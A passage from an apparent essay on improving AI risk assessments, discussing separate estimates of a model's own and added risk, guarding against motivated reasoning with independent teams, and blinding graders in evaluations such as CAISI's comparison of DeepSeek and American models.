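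Companies should also separate a model's own risk from the risk it adds to a world in which other developers have similar models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's August assessment gives both, which is better than giving only the second. In the earlier example with ten companies, an assessment of added risk would show half a point for each company and omit the 15 percent. The first figure measures the danger the public faces, while the second may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a model. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably object that the company should not make that decision alone.

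Writing the estimate first does not by itself stop motivated reasoning. Its writers will usually know what their employer hopes to do, and a manager who dislikes an estimate of 35 percent can ask them to reconsider. An organisation could make this harder by having two teams estimate the risk independently and keeping both first drafts. If the teams disagreed, say at 5 and 30 percent, the people deciding on the release would at least know how much the estimate depended on judgment.

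### Graders who don't know whose system it is

Hiding the developer's name and country is most useful when graders score individual answers, since labels can change an AI judge's scores and irrelevant information can sway human experts. CAISI could mix answers from DeepSeek with answers from American models, remove anything that identifies the source, and have graders score them in random order. This would take little effort and would address any suspicion that the graders were harder on Chinese models. It would not address objections to the choice of questions, so evaluators could also agree on the questions before seeing how any of the models did on them, or let researchers from each country contribute half.

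Blinding is less effective for a document like Anthropic's risk report. A reviewer has to know how the company trained the model, who uses it and how the company monitors it, and she will recognize the company from those details. But she doesn't need to know how close the nearest competitor is or when the company hopes to release the model. A company could withhold both facts from its evaluators until they have written down their estimates, although anyone who reads the news will probably have a fair idea of how close the competitor is.
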